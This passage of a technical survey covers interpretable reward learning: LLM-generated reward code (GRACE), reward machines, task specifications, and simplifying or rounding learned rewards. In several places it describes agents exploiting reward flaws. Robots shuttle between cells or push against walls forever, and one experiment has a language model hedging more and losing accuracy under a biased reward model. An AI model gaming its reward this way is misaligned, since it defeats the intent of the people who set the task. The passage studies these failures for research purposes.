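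5. The search keeps the best functions, old and new, and returns to step 2. The published settings are 20 functions and 100 generations.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on the best function. The agent's trajectories become new negative examples, and the search starts again.

Step 6 is useful because an agent trying to earn reward may well find a loophole that random behaviour would rarely expose. Sapora and colleagues repeated the step ten times on simulated walking robots and skipped it on the other tasks.

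The fitness of a reward function r is AIRL's training objective:

fitness(r) = E[log D(s)] over expert states + E[log(1 − D(s))] over negative states, with D(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a|s)).

Suppose there is one expert state and one negative state, with an action probability π of 0.25 in both. A function that gives the expert state 2 and the negative state −2 has a fitness of −0.033 − 0.433 ≈ −0.47. A function that gives both states 0 has a fitness of −1.83, so the first is about four times as likely as the second to become a parent in the search. The search still sometimes chooses weaker functions, because a correction might turn one of them into the best.

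Both logarithms are negative, so fitness cannot exceed 0. Sapora and colleagues report a "fitness" of 1.0, but they mean that every expert state gets a higher reward than every negative one. This measures accuracy, and its result can conflict with the formula's. One of their published functions returns 100 for success and between 0 and 1 for anything else. It ranks the states correctly, but exp r is at least 1 everywhere, so D, the probability that a state is the expert's, is at least one half even for failures.

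For the walking robots, the search took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task, consistent with 20 new functions in each of 100 generations. The number was similar for GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B. The user has to read only the final function, but the search must be repeated for each new task.

### Eight demonstrations and one positive state each

The most detailed tests used BabyAI, a collection of small grid tasks with written instructions, such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues recorded about 500 expert and 500 random trajectories for each of 20 tasks. They used at most 16 trajectories per task in the search and kept the rest for testing.

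Accuracy on the test data was well above chance with a single demonstration and reached 1.0 with eight. Negative examples mattered less, since one was enough for an accuracy of 0.95 with enough demonstrations. When the search had to find a single function for all the tasks, with eight expert and eight random trajectories per task, it converged in under 100 generations.

These are very small amounts of data, but the labels make the problem easier. A BabyAI episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, and Sapora and colleagues count only the last state of each demonstration as positive. The labels therefore identify the success state, and the search only has to find what distinguishes it from the others. This favours a reward for success alone. An IRL method that treated every demonstrated state as good would first have to infer that the walk to the ball was only a means of reaching it.

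The last state can also omit part of the task. In one task, the agent has to open two doors in a given order, but both are open at the end whichever it opened first, and GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. In another, the agent has to swap two balls between two rooms, and GRACE sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. An agent acting at random seldom does that, so few of the negative examples contradict the faulty rule. Sapora and colleagues point out that one well-chosen negative trajectory fixes such errors, but someone has to notice the error first.

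Accuracy also reached 1.0 on recordings of people using Android's Clock app, with 8 to 12 demonstrations per task. The negative examples came from other apps, such as the calendar and calculator, so a function that only recognised the right screen of the Clock app would separate most of them from the demonstrations.

### Checking two of GRACE's programs

GRACE's reward for setting a timer in the Clock app is 220 lines long. It takes the requested time from the user's instruction and the current setting from a text description of the screen. If the two match, it returns 100. Otherwise it returns 0.2 for having the Timer tab open, plus up to 0.7 for the share of digits that are correct so far. For a five-minute timer, entered as 5, 0, 0, the reward is 0.43 after the first digit, 0.67 after the second and 100 after the third.

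A patient programmer can check much of this. The partial rewards add up to at most 0.9 per step, and training episodes last 20 steps, so an agent that stays on a nearly correct timer collects at most 18. The reward of 100 for success is large enough to outweigh that. The function also caps partial rewards at 0.99, which has no effect because they never exceed 0.9.

Careful reading also reveals faults in the function. It matches hours only after a digit, so it parses "an hour and 30 minutes" as 30 minutes and gives a reward of 100 for the wrong timer. If it finds no number, as in "half an hour", it defaults to one minute.

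A reader can't judge other possible faults from the code alone. The function reads any screen description containing "5 minutes 0 seconds" as a five-minute timer. If the app describes a longer timer as "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds", the function ignores the hour and accepts it as five minutes. A reader has to open the app to check whether it uses that wording.

The reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has only 36 lines and no helper functions, yet it is easier to misread. The code penalizes negative values in features 0 and 1, although according to its comments the expert's states usually have such values and the function gives a bonus for them. It adds 2 × min(0, x), which lowers the reward whenever x is negative, and a later line subtracts another half point per unit. A value of −1 in either feature therefore lowers the reward by 2.5, while a value of +1 lowers it by only 2.

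The search never detects such a mistake, because fitness depends on what a function returns, not on its comments. A wrong line can also remain in the function if other lines separate the states well enough. Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, so their performance would not have revealed the error either.

With the duplicate lines combined, the Hopper reward is a sum of nine curves, one per feature, each made of two straight pieces. It is an additive model, the kind Chang and colleagues fitted to hospital records, and a plot of the nine curves would be much easier to read than the code.

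The Hopper comments also label high values of six other features as signs of the learner. The function penalizes these values because earlier agents had them, and the comments don't explain why they would be bad for hopping. The reward therefore depends partly on the agents it was trained against, as a discriminator's output does.

### Is code readable?

Sapora and colleagues call code rewards "inherently interpretable". Their own listings only partly support this. Anyone who knows Python can follow each line, and can test the function on an invented state in seconds. Understanding the whole reward takes much more, and the amount varies widely:

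| Reward | Printed lines | What else the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (Zhou and Li) | About 15 | How `pred` recognises each event |
| ObstructedMaze (Zhou and Li) | More than 40 | The same, and how later events change earlier rewards |
| Hopper (Sapora and colleagues) | 36 | What each numbered feature measures |
| Android timer (Sapora and colleagues) | 220 | How the Clock app words its screen |

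GRACE's fitness has no penalty for length, so its programs can grow with every correction. Each mutation has to fix a few misjudged states, and adding a special case is often the easiest way to do that. The timer function has four methods for finding the current setting on the screen. It also defines helper functions that recognise a running timer and the keypad, but the reward never uses them, which a reader can discover only by searching the rest of the code.

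Helper functions make a program quicker to read if their names are accurate. In the search for one reward covering all the BabyAI tasks, the language model wrote many new helpers in the first ten generations and mostly reused existing ones after that. A reader who has checked the function that locates the agent need not check it again in the next task. But an error in a shared helper affects every reward that uses it. For example, an early BabyAI function had the wrong code number for a colour, which would have affected any task with an object of that colour. Only someone who knows the simulator's numbering could spot the error.

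Most of the numbers in these programs have no stated reason. For example, it is unclear why the timer function gives 0.2 rather than 0.1 for opening the right tab, or why Hopper's feature 5 has a weight of 3. In Zhou and Li's method, the constraints at least show what the engineer wanted from the values. GRACE's numbers are the language model's guesses, and the search kept them because they separated the examples.

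GRACE can work with so few demonstrations partly because its language model was trained on a great deal of code and text about apps, grids and robots. The timer function, for instance, treats a visible "Pause" button as the sign of a running timer. That guess is sensible, but such guesses make it hard to tell which parts of a reward reflect the expert's behaviour and which reflect the model's prior knowledge. If an expert has an unusual goal, the model may write a reward for the usual one instead, and that reward will look reasonable to a reader.

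BabyAI has been public since 2018, so the language model may also have seen its source code. Sapora and colleagues therefore added three new tasks. The model could not have copied an existing reward for these tasks, but they use the same kinds of objects, so familiarity with the environment still helps. The results were mixed. In a task where the agent must find the door that matches a key, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward.

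Like the formulas and trees, these programs are poorly suited to raw images. GRACE's BabyAI rewards take a table of objects and colours as input, and its Android rewards take a text description of the screen. Sapora and colleagues also had trouble with Humanoid, a simulated robot whose many joints are described by a long list of numbers. They suspect that the language model cannot reason well about such lists.

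### Methods that need more than demonstrations

Several other systems also use language models to write reward code, but they solve a different problem. Eureka (2023) starts with a description of the task, trains agents on each candidate reward, measures their performance with the true reward and asks the language model for improvements. It is therefore useful when somebody can already score success and wants a reward that is easier to learn from, but it cannot discover what an expert was trying to do. Code as Reward needs a task description or a set of goal states.

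GRACE does not need the true reward, but the claim that it works without a task description is only partly true. In the Android tasks and the combined BabyAI search, each demonstration comes with the instruction the expert followed, and the reward function takes that instruction as input. An instruction to go to the red ball describes most of the task. The walking-robot tasks are a better test of the claim because the search has only states to work with. The reward for one of these robots, Hopper, is also the hardest of the published programs to connect to a purpose.

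*CORE* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates reward code from demonstrations for agents that use websites and phones. It turns each recorded action into a short description, such as clicking the link "Add to Wish List". A language model compares these descriptions with the stated goal, picks out the key steps, and writes a small Python function for each one that returns 1 if the agent has completed that step and 0 if not.

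Each of these functions does one thing, so checking them individually is much easier than checking a 220-line reward. But the set is tied to the expert's route, so an agent that reaches the goal another way fails some of the checks. CORE then uses the environment's success signal to determine whether the agent succeeded, and if so, writes new functions for the alternative route. CORE therefore needs a description of the goal in words and a true success signal as well as the demonstrations.

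In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) build rewards from goals described in words, without expert demonstrations. Their system first searches for small programs that detect events in a physics simulation, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle, and then combines them into a reward for the stated goal. Unlike GRACE's fitness, their search score penalizes long programs. These detectors could replace the hand-written `pred` in Zhou and Li's method, but they would not transfer between simulators, because Memery and Subr have to learn a separate library for each one.

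## Rewards that depend on what has happened so far

Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and then open a door. Reaching the door should earn a reward only if the robot already has the key, so the reward cannot depend on position alone. In a corridor of five cells, the key is in cell 1, the door is in cell 5 and the robot starts in cell 3. The expert goes left to the key and then right to the door, passing through cell 3 again. A reward that depends only on the cell cannot explain why the expert prefers left in cell 3 the first time and right the second time.

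A reward that depends on the history in this way is *non-Markovian*. A program can express one by counting past events, and an engineer who knows that the key matters can add "has the key" to the state. Other methods try to infer from the demonstrations what the robot has to remember. They look for a finite automaton, which is simple enough that an algorithm can search over its structure as well as its numbers.

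### A reward machine for the key and the door

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced *reward machines* in 2018. A reward machine has a small set of nodes, which record progress through the task. Each step in the environment produces an event, and the current node and the event together determine the next node and the reward. This machine describes the key-and-door task:

| Current node | Event: key | Event: door | Event: nothing |
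|---|---|---|---|
| A, no key yet (start) | go to B, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| B, has the key | stay, reward 0 | go to C, reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |
| C, finished | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |

Only one of the nine entries has a nonzero reward, so the reward takes two values. To train on this machine, an agent tracks both its cell and the current node, which gives 5 × 3 = 15 combined states. The reward for a step depends only on the combined state and the next event, so ordinary reinforcement learning works again.

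### Inferring a machine from behaviour alone

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, search for the reward machine that best explains an expert's behaviour, without seeing any rewards. The user has to supply the list of events, the number of nodes and the possible reward values.

Even then, the number of candidates is enormous. With n nodes, m events and G reward values, there are (nG)ⁿᵐ ways to fill in the table. The key-and-door task has 6⁹ candidates, or about 10 million. A fourth event raises this to 2.2 billion, and seven nodes with six events give about 10⁴⁸.

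To score a candidate, the method runs the recorded events through it, which gives the node u at each step. It then solves the task for that machine and obtains Q(s, u, a), the return from taking action a in state s at node u and acting optimally afterwards. The model assumes that the expert chooses a with probability

exp(αQ(s, u, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(s, u, b)),

where a larger α means a more reliable expert. The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all recorded actions.

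In the corridor, let γ = 0.9 and α = 50, the value Topper and colleagues used. Under the correct machine, going left first from cell 3 gives a return of 0.59, and going right first gives 0.48. The model therefore predicts left with probability 0.996. A rival machine that rewards reaching the door without the key predicts left with probability 0.0002. The expert's first step, to the left, alone makes the correct machine about 5,000 times as likely as its rival.

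Topper and colleagues give each entry a prior probability of 3/4 of having zero reward and 3/5 of staying at the same node. With three nodes and two reward values, each extra nonzero reward or move between nodes divides a machine's prior probability by three. The prior therefore favours sparse tables, but not machines with fewer nodes, since the number of nodes is fixed.

The search uses *simulated annealing*. It starts with a random machine and repeatedly proposes a changed version. At first each entry changes with probability 0.5, and this probability gradually falls until only one or two entries change at a time. When the search changed a single entry at a time from the start, it got stuck at machines that needed several corrections at once.

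The search always accepts a better machine and sometimes accepts a worse one. Ordinary annealing raises the ratio of the two machines' posterior probabilities to the power 1/T, where the "temperature" T falls over time. But with a large α, the likelihoods differ so much that the prior has no influence. Topper and colleagues therefore apply the temperature only to the likelihood:

probability of accepting = min(1, (likelihood ratio)^(1/T) × prior ratio).

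Suppose a proposed machine makes the demonstrations e²⁰⁰ times less likely but has one fewer nonzero reward, which the prior favors by a factor of 3. At T = 200, the likelihood term is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. Ordinary annealing would shrink the factor of 3 to 1.006 and accept the proposal 37% of the time. The modified rule keeps the full factor of 3 and always accepts the proposal, because 0.37 × 3 is more than 1.

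The method uses the same weighting to choose which machine to return, so that machine may not be the most probable one under the model. At T = 200, the weighting makes 25,000 recorded actions effectively count as 125.

### What the inferred machines got right

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small grids. In the first, a robot has to recharge while avoiding lava, and must dry itself on a towel first if it has stepped in water. In the second, it has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The third is the same, except that strong coffee earns 2 and weak coffee earns 1. They ran each search three times, kept the best-scoring machine and trained an agent on it:

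| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Machines tried per search | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 of 25 steps | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 of 100 steps | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two coffees | 4 | 300 of 100 steps | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could beat the expert because the expert was deliberately noisy, while the agent fully optimised the inferred reward.

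The machine for the coffee task was exactly right. The machine for two coffees had one wrong entry, where stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee led to the node for weak coffee instead of ending the task. This error has no effect on an agent that avoids decorations.

The recharge machine had a more serious fault because it also rewarded recharging while wet. The agent still got a perfect score because the best route has no water on it. Topper and colleagues explain that the expert rarely got wet, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about being wet. The high temperature may have made this worse by giving that evidence less weight. With only three nodes in the machine, a reader who knows the task can see at once that the rule about being wet is missing.

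### Yes-or-no task specifications

A simpler option is to give a reward of 1 to any episode that satisfies a rule and 0 to any other. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, call such a rule a *specification*. To score a candidate, they compare p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, with q, the probability that random actions would satisfy it:

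score = number of demonstrations × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

If p is smaller than q, the score is 0. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. A rule scores well if the expert usually satisfies it and a random agent seldom would. With five demonstrations and invented values of q, the corridor might give these scores:

| Candidate rule | p | q | Score |
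|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corridor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reach the door | 1 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| Fetch the key, then reach the door | 1 | 0.05 | 15.0 |
| The same, if one demonstration fails | 0.8 | 0.05 | 9.5 |

The correct rule scores highest even if one demonstration breaks it, unlike in Scobee and Sastry's constraint inference. But the score favours strict rules. The rule "repeat one of these five demonstrations exactly" would outscore all the others, so the list of candidates has to exclude such rules.

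Calculating q is the slow part. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues save time by recording which rules imply which others. If two rules fit the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the stricter rule scores at least as high, so the algorithm can skip the looser one.

They tested the method on the recharge task, which Topper and colleagues later reused. The robot already had rules to recharge and avoid lava, and an operator gave five demonstrations to convey the rule about water. The algorithm calculated q for 172 of the 930 candidates and took about 95 seconds. It found exactly the right rule, that after being in water the robot must not recharge until it has visited the drying tile.

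This is the rule that the Bayesian method missed with 1,000 demonstrations. The comparison is unfair because the operator chose the five demonstrations to teach this rule, and the candidates came from a short grammar written for the task. Topper and colleagues say their method "compares favorably" with the binary one, but they never ran it. They estimated that working out which of their millions of machines imply which others would take weeks or months. The binary method also cannot express that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak coffee.

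Specifications are easy to combine. A robot that must obey two rules gets a reward of 1 only if it satisfies both, whereas the effect of adding two numerical rewards depends on their relative sizes. In an example from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, maximum-entropy IRL learned numerical rewards for recharging and avoiding lava. The best route under these rewards avoided the lava on the original grid but went through it after one charging tile was removed.

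Later work made the search faster. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) switches to the causal version of the maximum-entropy model and cuts the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) replaces the fixed list of candidates with a series of smaller problems, such as finding a small automaton that fits labelled example sequences.

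### Learning the automaton first

Scoring a reward machine as a whole is slow because the method has to solve the task for every candidate. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) introduces SMIRL, which avoids this by finding the nodes and transitions first and then the rewards.

The first stage looks for an automaton that makes the next event predictable. For each step, it counts the different events that follow that step's combination of node and event anywhere in the demonstrations, then adds up the logarithms of these counts. In the corridor, an automaton with a single node has a count of 3 after "nothing", because the next event may be "nothing", "key" or "door". If the automaton changes node at the key, the count falls to 2, because "nothing" can be followed only by "nothing" or "key" before the change and only by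 "nothing" or "door" after it. The total for one demonstration falls from 5 log 3 ≈ 5.5 to 5 log 2 ≈ 3.5.

The second stage runs maximum-entropy IRL on the combined states, with a separate weight for each event at each node.

An automaton that counted every step of the corridor demonstration would predict each event perfectly and bring the total to 0, but it would describe the route rather than the goal. SMIRL limits the number of nodes to prevent this, with only partial success. For a task of delivering coffee and mail, SMIRL learned six nodes when four would be enough. One of the extra transitions occurs at a location unrelated to the task, which the expert happened to cross on the way to the coffee.

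SMIRL learned all four multi-step tasks in a simulated office, while two IRL methods without memory failed on all of them. It also learned three of four tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to touch coloured balls in a certain order. On the fourth, which needs an automaton with seven nodes, SMIRL did worse than a method without memory. Saqur and colleagues suspect that the search settled on a wrong automaton.

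In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) infer the automaton from a demonstrator's answers to queries. Their algorithm proposes a sequence of subgoals, and the demonstrator tries it and reports whether it completed the task. After enough answers, the algorithm builds an automaton and trains a neural reward network that takes the current node as an input. If the resulting policy fails too often, the algorithm finds a sequence that the automaton misclassifies and queries the demonstrator again.

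In the hardest test, a flying robot had to visit regions of type 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and any other order meant failure. On ten new maps, the method succeeded 96% of the time. A network with one memory bit per region type succeeded 11% of the time, because a bit that records "has visited type 0" cannot distinguish the first visit from the second. A network without memory almost never succeeded.

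The questions make the problem much easier because, as Topper and colleagues point out, the yes-or-no answers reveal part of the reward, information that IRL normally lacks. A person can follow how the automaton represents the task, but the result is only partly readable because a neural network produces the rewards at each node.

### Several machines that fit equally well

Different machines can lead to the same behaviour. The key-and-door machine could instead give 0.45 for picking up the key, −0.05 for each step in between and 0.5 for reaching the door with the key. With γ = 0.9, this is the original reward plus potential shaping, with a potential of 0.5 at node B, so the best policy is the same. Topper and colleagues rule out this version by listing the allowed reward values in advance. SMIRL has no such list, and its machine for coffee and mail gives the robot 0.80 for fetching the coffee,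 although the true reward comes only with the final delivery.

The nodes can be ambiguous too. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers them from the expert's actions. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. In the corridor, the expert acts differently on its two visits to cell 3, so the machine needs at least two nodes. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories, uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes, and then infers the rewards.

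The algorithm is guaranteed to find a machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one if it is given the expert's policy after every history up to a certain length. For a task that involves patrolling four rooms on a 16-cell grid, the guarantee requires histories of up to 256 steps, but six steps were enough in practice. The solver took less than a second and found only the true machine and copies with the nodes renumbered. Shehab and colleagues leave the harder problem of estimating the policy from a limited number of demonstrations to future work.

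In another task, the expert's behaviour does not reveal that success and failure are separate nodes. A robot has to stack blocks in two arrangements, one after the other, without going through a forbidden arrangement. The true machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for failure. Nothing the robot does after succeeding or failing makes any difference, so the expert acts at random in both cases. More than 1,000 four-node machines fit this behaviour. Only one three-node machine fits it, not counting renumbered copies, but that machine merges success and failure into a single node. The rewards for entering that node still differ between the two outcomes, but a reader who looks only at the nodes would not know that the task can fail.

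### Events that nobody has named

All of these methods need someone to name the relevant events in advance and write code that detects them. If the list for the corridor includes "door" but not "key", no machine can express the task. The best available explanation might be that the door gives a reward after six steps. A robot trained on that reward could walk back and forth for six steps and then go to the door without the key.

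The methods differ in what else they need besides demonstrations:

| Method | What the user supplies |
|---|---|
| Topper and colleagues | Events, number of nodes, possible reward values |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Events, a grammar for candidate rules |
| Saqur and colleagues | Events, maximum number of nodes |
| Memarian and colleagues | Events, answers about which sequences complete the task |
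| Shehab and colleagues | Events, the expert's policy after many histories, maximum number of nodes |

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the need for named events. Each transition in their machines has a condition on the raw state, such as "x is between 5 and 6 and y is between 5 and 6", instead of an event such as "reaches the office". (Zhou and Li use the same name for a version of their fill-in-the-blanks method.)

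The user supplies a template for the conditions, for example an interval for each variable, and the algorithm finds the numbers. It begins with a one-node machine and trains an agent. Whenever the machine's predicted reward differs from the one the agent receives, the algorithm saves the episode and looks for the machine with the fewest nodes that fits all saved episodes.

The algorithm therefore has to observe the true reward at every step, which demonstrations do not provide. It solves an easier problem than IRL, and without rewards it could not detect that a machine is wrong.

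Krug and Neider tested it in an office where a robot had to visit three places in order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The agents learned optimal policies when positions were whole numbers, and good but not optimal ones when positions were continuous. In the continuous case, the edges of the learned regions were slightly off, by about 0.002 or less where Krug and Neider compared them. With the conditions given in advance, the learned machine had one node fewer than the true one, but the two were equivalent because the missing node only mattered after the episode ended.

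Conditions on raw variables are precise, but a reader needs a map to know that the region between 5 and 6 is an office.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, attempt the harder case where the learner is given neither named events nor rewards. They infer the reward machine from raw states and the expert's policy. Their algorithm can request extensions of particular trajectories to reduce the data it needs. So far they have demonstrated it only on grid worlds.

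## Simplifying or rounding a neural reward after training

Formulas, programs and automata need inputs that somebody has already named. Training a neural reward and then simplifying it works with any input a network can handle, including images and text. But the agent may train on the original network while people read the simplified version.

### Searching for a sparser equivalent

Potential shaping can turn a sparse reward into a dense one without changing the best policy. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use it in the opposite direction. They add a shaping term to a learned reward r to get a new reward r′, and search for the potential Φ that minimises a function J(r′). The user then inspects r′ instead of r. One version of J is the average of |r′| over a set of steps, which favours sparse rewards. Another is the average absolute difference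 between consecutive rewards, which favours smooth ones. Jenner and Gleave also tried log(1 + |x|) in place of |x| in both. On small problems they look for a separate potential value for each state, and on larger ones they usually train a small neural network to compute Φ. The method only requires evaluating the reward network, not access to its internals.

Because r′ differs from r only by a shaping term, the search cannot change the optimal policy. If it stops early, the resulting reward is less simple than it could be but still equivalent to r.

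Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner. They disguised this reward with three potentials: the distance to the goal, its negative, and random numbers. Each time, the search returned a reward close to the original. It also roughly recovered a dense reward for following a diagonal path.

The cost functions do not count nonzero entries, however, and this can matter. In the four-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, minimising the average of |r′| over the six steps does not recover the reward for docking:

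| Step | Shaped reward | Original reward | Lowest-cost equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 3, into the dock | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Left from cell 1, into the wall | −0.1 | 0 | −0.081 |
| Left from cell 2 | −1.1 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Left from cell 3 | −1.2 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Sum of absolute values | 5.9 | 1 | 0.442 |

The last column appears to penalize going left and no longer rewards docking. It also has a lower logarithmic cost than the original. With eight or more cells before the dock, the penalties for going left would add up to more than 1, and the single reward for docking would have the lowest sum. That may be why the results were good on the larger grids.

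Any later change that is not an exact shaping term can alter the best policy. For example, rounding the last column to the nearest 0.2 removes the penalty for pushing against the wall, so a robot that pushes against it forever gets the same return as one that docks.

The results on learned rewards were worse. Jenner and Gleave trained AIRL on demonstrations in the same grids, and no potential could bring its reward close to the true one. Rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories also stayed noisy. In mountain car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, preprocessing made the learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. When Jenner and Gleave shaped the true reward themselves, preprocessing removed most or all of the shaping, so they conclude that the leftover noise is probably real error in the learned reward. Preprocessing is useful even when the result is hard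 to read, because it helps separate harmless shaping from mistakes.

### Fitting a tree to the network's outputs

*Distillation* trains a simple model to reproduce a complex one. To distil a neural reward into a decision tree, one samples steps, records the network's reward for each, and grows a tree to predict those rewards. This is easier than growing a tree from demonstrations, as Levine and colleagues did, because the network provides a target reward for each step.

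Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos took a related approach in 2019. According to Jenner and Gleave, they fitted a simple model to the whole reward function and used it to estimate how much each feature matters. They also used LIME, a method that explains one output at a time by fitting a simple model to nearby inputs.

The usual measure of fit is the average squared difference between the tree's reward and the network's over the sampled steps. This measures agreement with the network rather than with the expert, so a tree that fits perfectly reproduces all of the network's mistakes. An auditor wants those mistakes reproduced, but a low fit error is not evidence that the reward is right.

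A simplified reward can also have a small average error and still change behaviour a lot. Suppose the network gives 1 for docking and 0 otherwise, and one sampled step in a thousand enters the dock. A single-leaf tree that always returns 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001, but an agent trained on it has no incentive to dock.

Errors also accumulate over time. If the tree gives 0.01 too much reward for a step the agent can repeat forever, the excess adds up to 0.01/(1 − γ), or 1 when γ = 0.99, which is as much as the agent gains from docking. Training the agent on the tree's rewards makes this worse, because training favors behavior that the tree overvalues, including in states the sample never covered.

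A performance guarantee requires a limit on the tree's largest error. If the tree's reward is within ε of the network's on every possible step, the return of any policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). The best policy for the tree then falls short of the best policy for the network by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), measured by the network's reward. Even with ε as small as 0.01, this limit is 2 when γ = 0.99, which is twice the reward for docking.

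A large fit error can be harmless, however, if the tree and the network differ mostly by shaping. It therefore makes sense to preprocess the reward before distilling it. In the corridor table, a tree needs six leaves to match the shaped column exactly, but only two to match the original reward.

### Rounding a reward model's scores

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a neural reward discrete to train better policies, not to make the reward readable. They work with *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers. Developers typically train these on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, not on demonstrations.

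Reward models often score equally good answers differently. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. The wrong answer "Jack Sock" scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

Viswanathan and colleagues define two measures. Let u be an answer's true quality, r its score, and ε a tolerance below which a difference in scores does not count:

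- *Discriminative ability* is the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b.
- *Specificity* is the probability that r(a) and r(b) differ by at most ε, given that a and b are equally good. *Oversensitivity* is 1 minus specificity.

Their main theorem assumes that answers are either good (u = 1) or bad (u = 0). The score is su plus a constant and a bias, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −s/2 and s/2. With s = 1 and the constant at 0, bad answers score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Every good answer beats every bad one, but two good answers almost never get the same score. For tolerances between 0 and 1,

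discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2 and specificity = ε(2 − ε).

A larger tolerance ε treats more equal answers as equal, but it also treats some unequal answers as equal. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. Rounding every score above 0.5 to 1 and every other score to 0 raises both measures to 1 at any tolerance below 1.

This follows almost directly from the assumption that the two ranges of scores never overlap, and it requires knowing the boundary between them. Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse a more realistic case in which the bias follows a normal distribution. If the gap between good and bad answers is twice the standard deviation of the bias, rounding at the midpoint gives a discriminative ability of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.73, compared with 0.92 and 0 for the raw scores with no tolerance. Rounding still has the better average of the two measures (0.72,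 against at most 0.68 for the raw scores at any tolerance), but it loses some of the ability to tell good answers from bad.

In practice nobody knows the boundary, so the method estimates which scores are too close to separate:

1. Score each answer in a batch four more times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units. This is *Monte Carlo dropout*, and the spread of the scores indicates how uncertain the network is.
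2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
3. Group the answers so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group.
4. Replace each score with the rank of its group.

For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and the threshold is 0.8. Suppose the spread is 2 points for every answer. Djokovic and Hsieh Su-wei, a doubles winner with a score of −8.2, then have a probability of 0.86 and share a group. Farah shares a group with Sock, the wrong answer, because the original scores were in the wrong order and rounding cannot correct the order.

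The method raised specificity for all four reward models on a set of questions with several right answers:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw and rounded (%) | Specificity, raw and rounded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2, 97.4 | 42.4, 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1, 96.0 | 45.2, 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0, 82.6 | 41.4, 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3, 85.4 | 35.4, 56.0 |

Rounding made all four models worse on the benchmark's own score, which depends largely on every right answer ranking above every wrong one. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that training results are a better test.

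One such test used a reward model built with a known flaw. In 80% of its training pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 20%, the answers were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words, such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and became less accurate. A model trained on rounded scores hedged less and kept its accuracy. Clipping extreme scores worked well when 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging, but failed badly at 20%.

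They then trained a language model on each of the four existing reward models under two settings and evaluated it on three test sets, giving 24 comparisons. They counted ten clear improvements and no regressions. But with Skywork V2 and one of the settings, average accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. They did not count this as a regression because the three runs differed so widely. In one run, the model had started answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, which also happened with raw scores.

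Rounding produced its largest gain on MATH with ArmoRM, where it raised the score from 20.8% to 45.1%. The language model had scored 47.2% before this training, so rounding mostly kept training from making the model worse. All the experiments used the same language model and training algorithm, and a difference of one standard deviation over three runs is weak evidence for any single comparison.

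These results may not carry over to rewards learned from demonstrations. A reward model scores a finished answer once, whereas a robot's reward applies to every step, and if it is shaped, the values have to cancel along the route. Rounding the shaped corridor reward to whole numbers breaks this cancellation. Each step right from cells 1 and 2 gives a reward of 1, each step left from cells 2 and 3 gives −1, and docking gives −2. Starting from cell 1, the robot gets a return of 0.28 if it docks and 1.47 if it shuttles between cells 2 and 3 forever.

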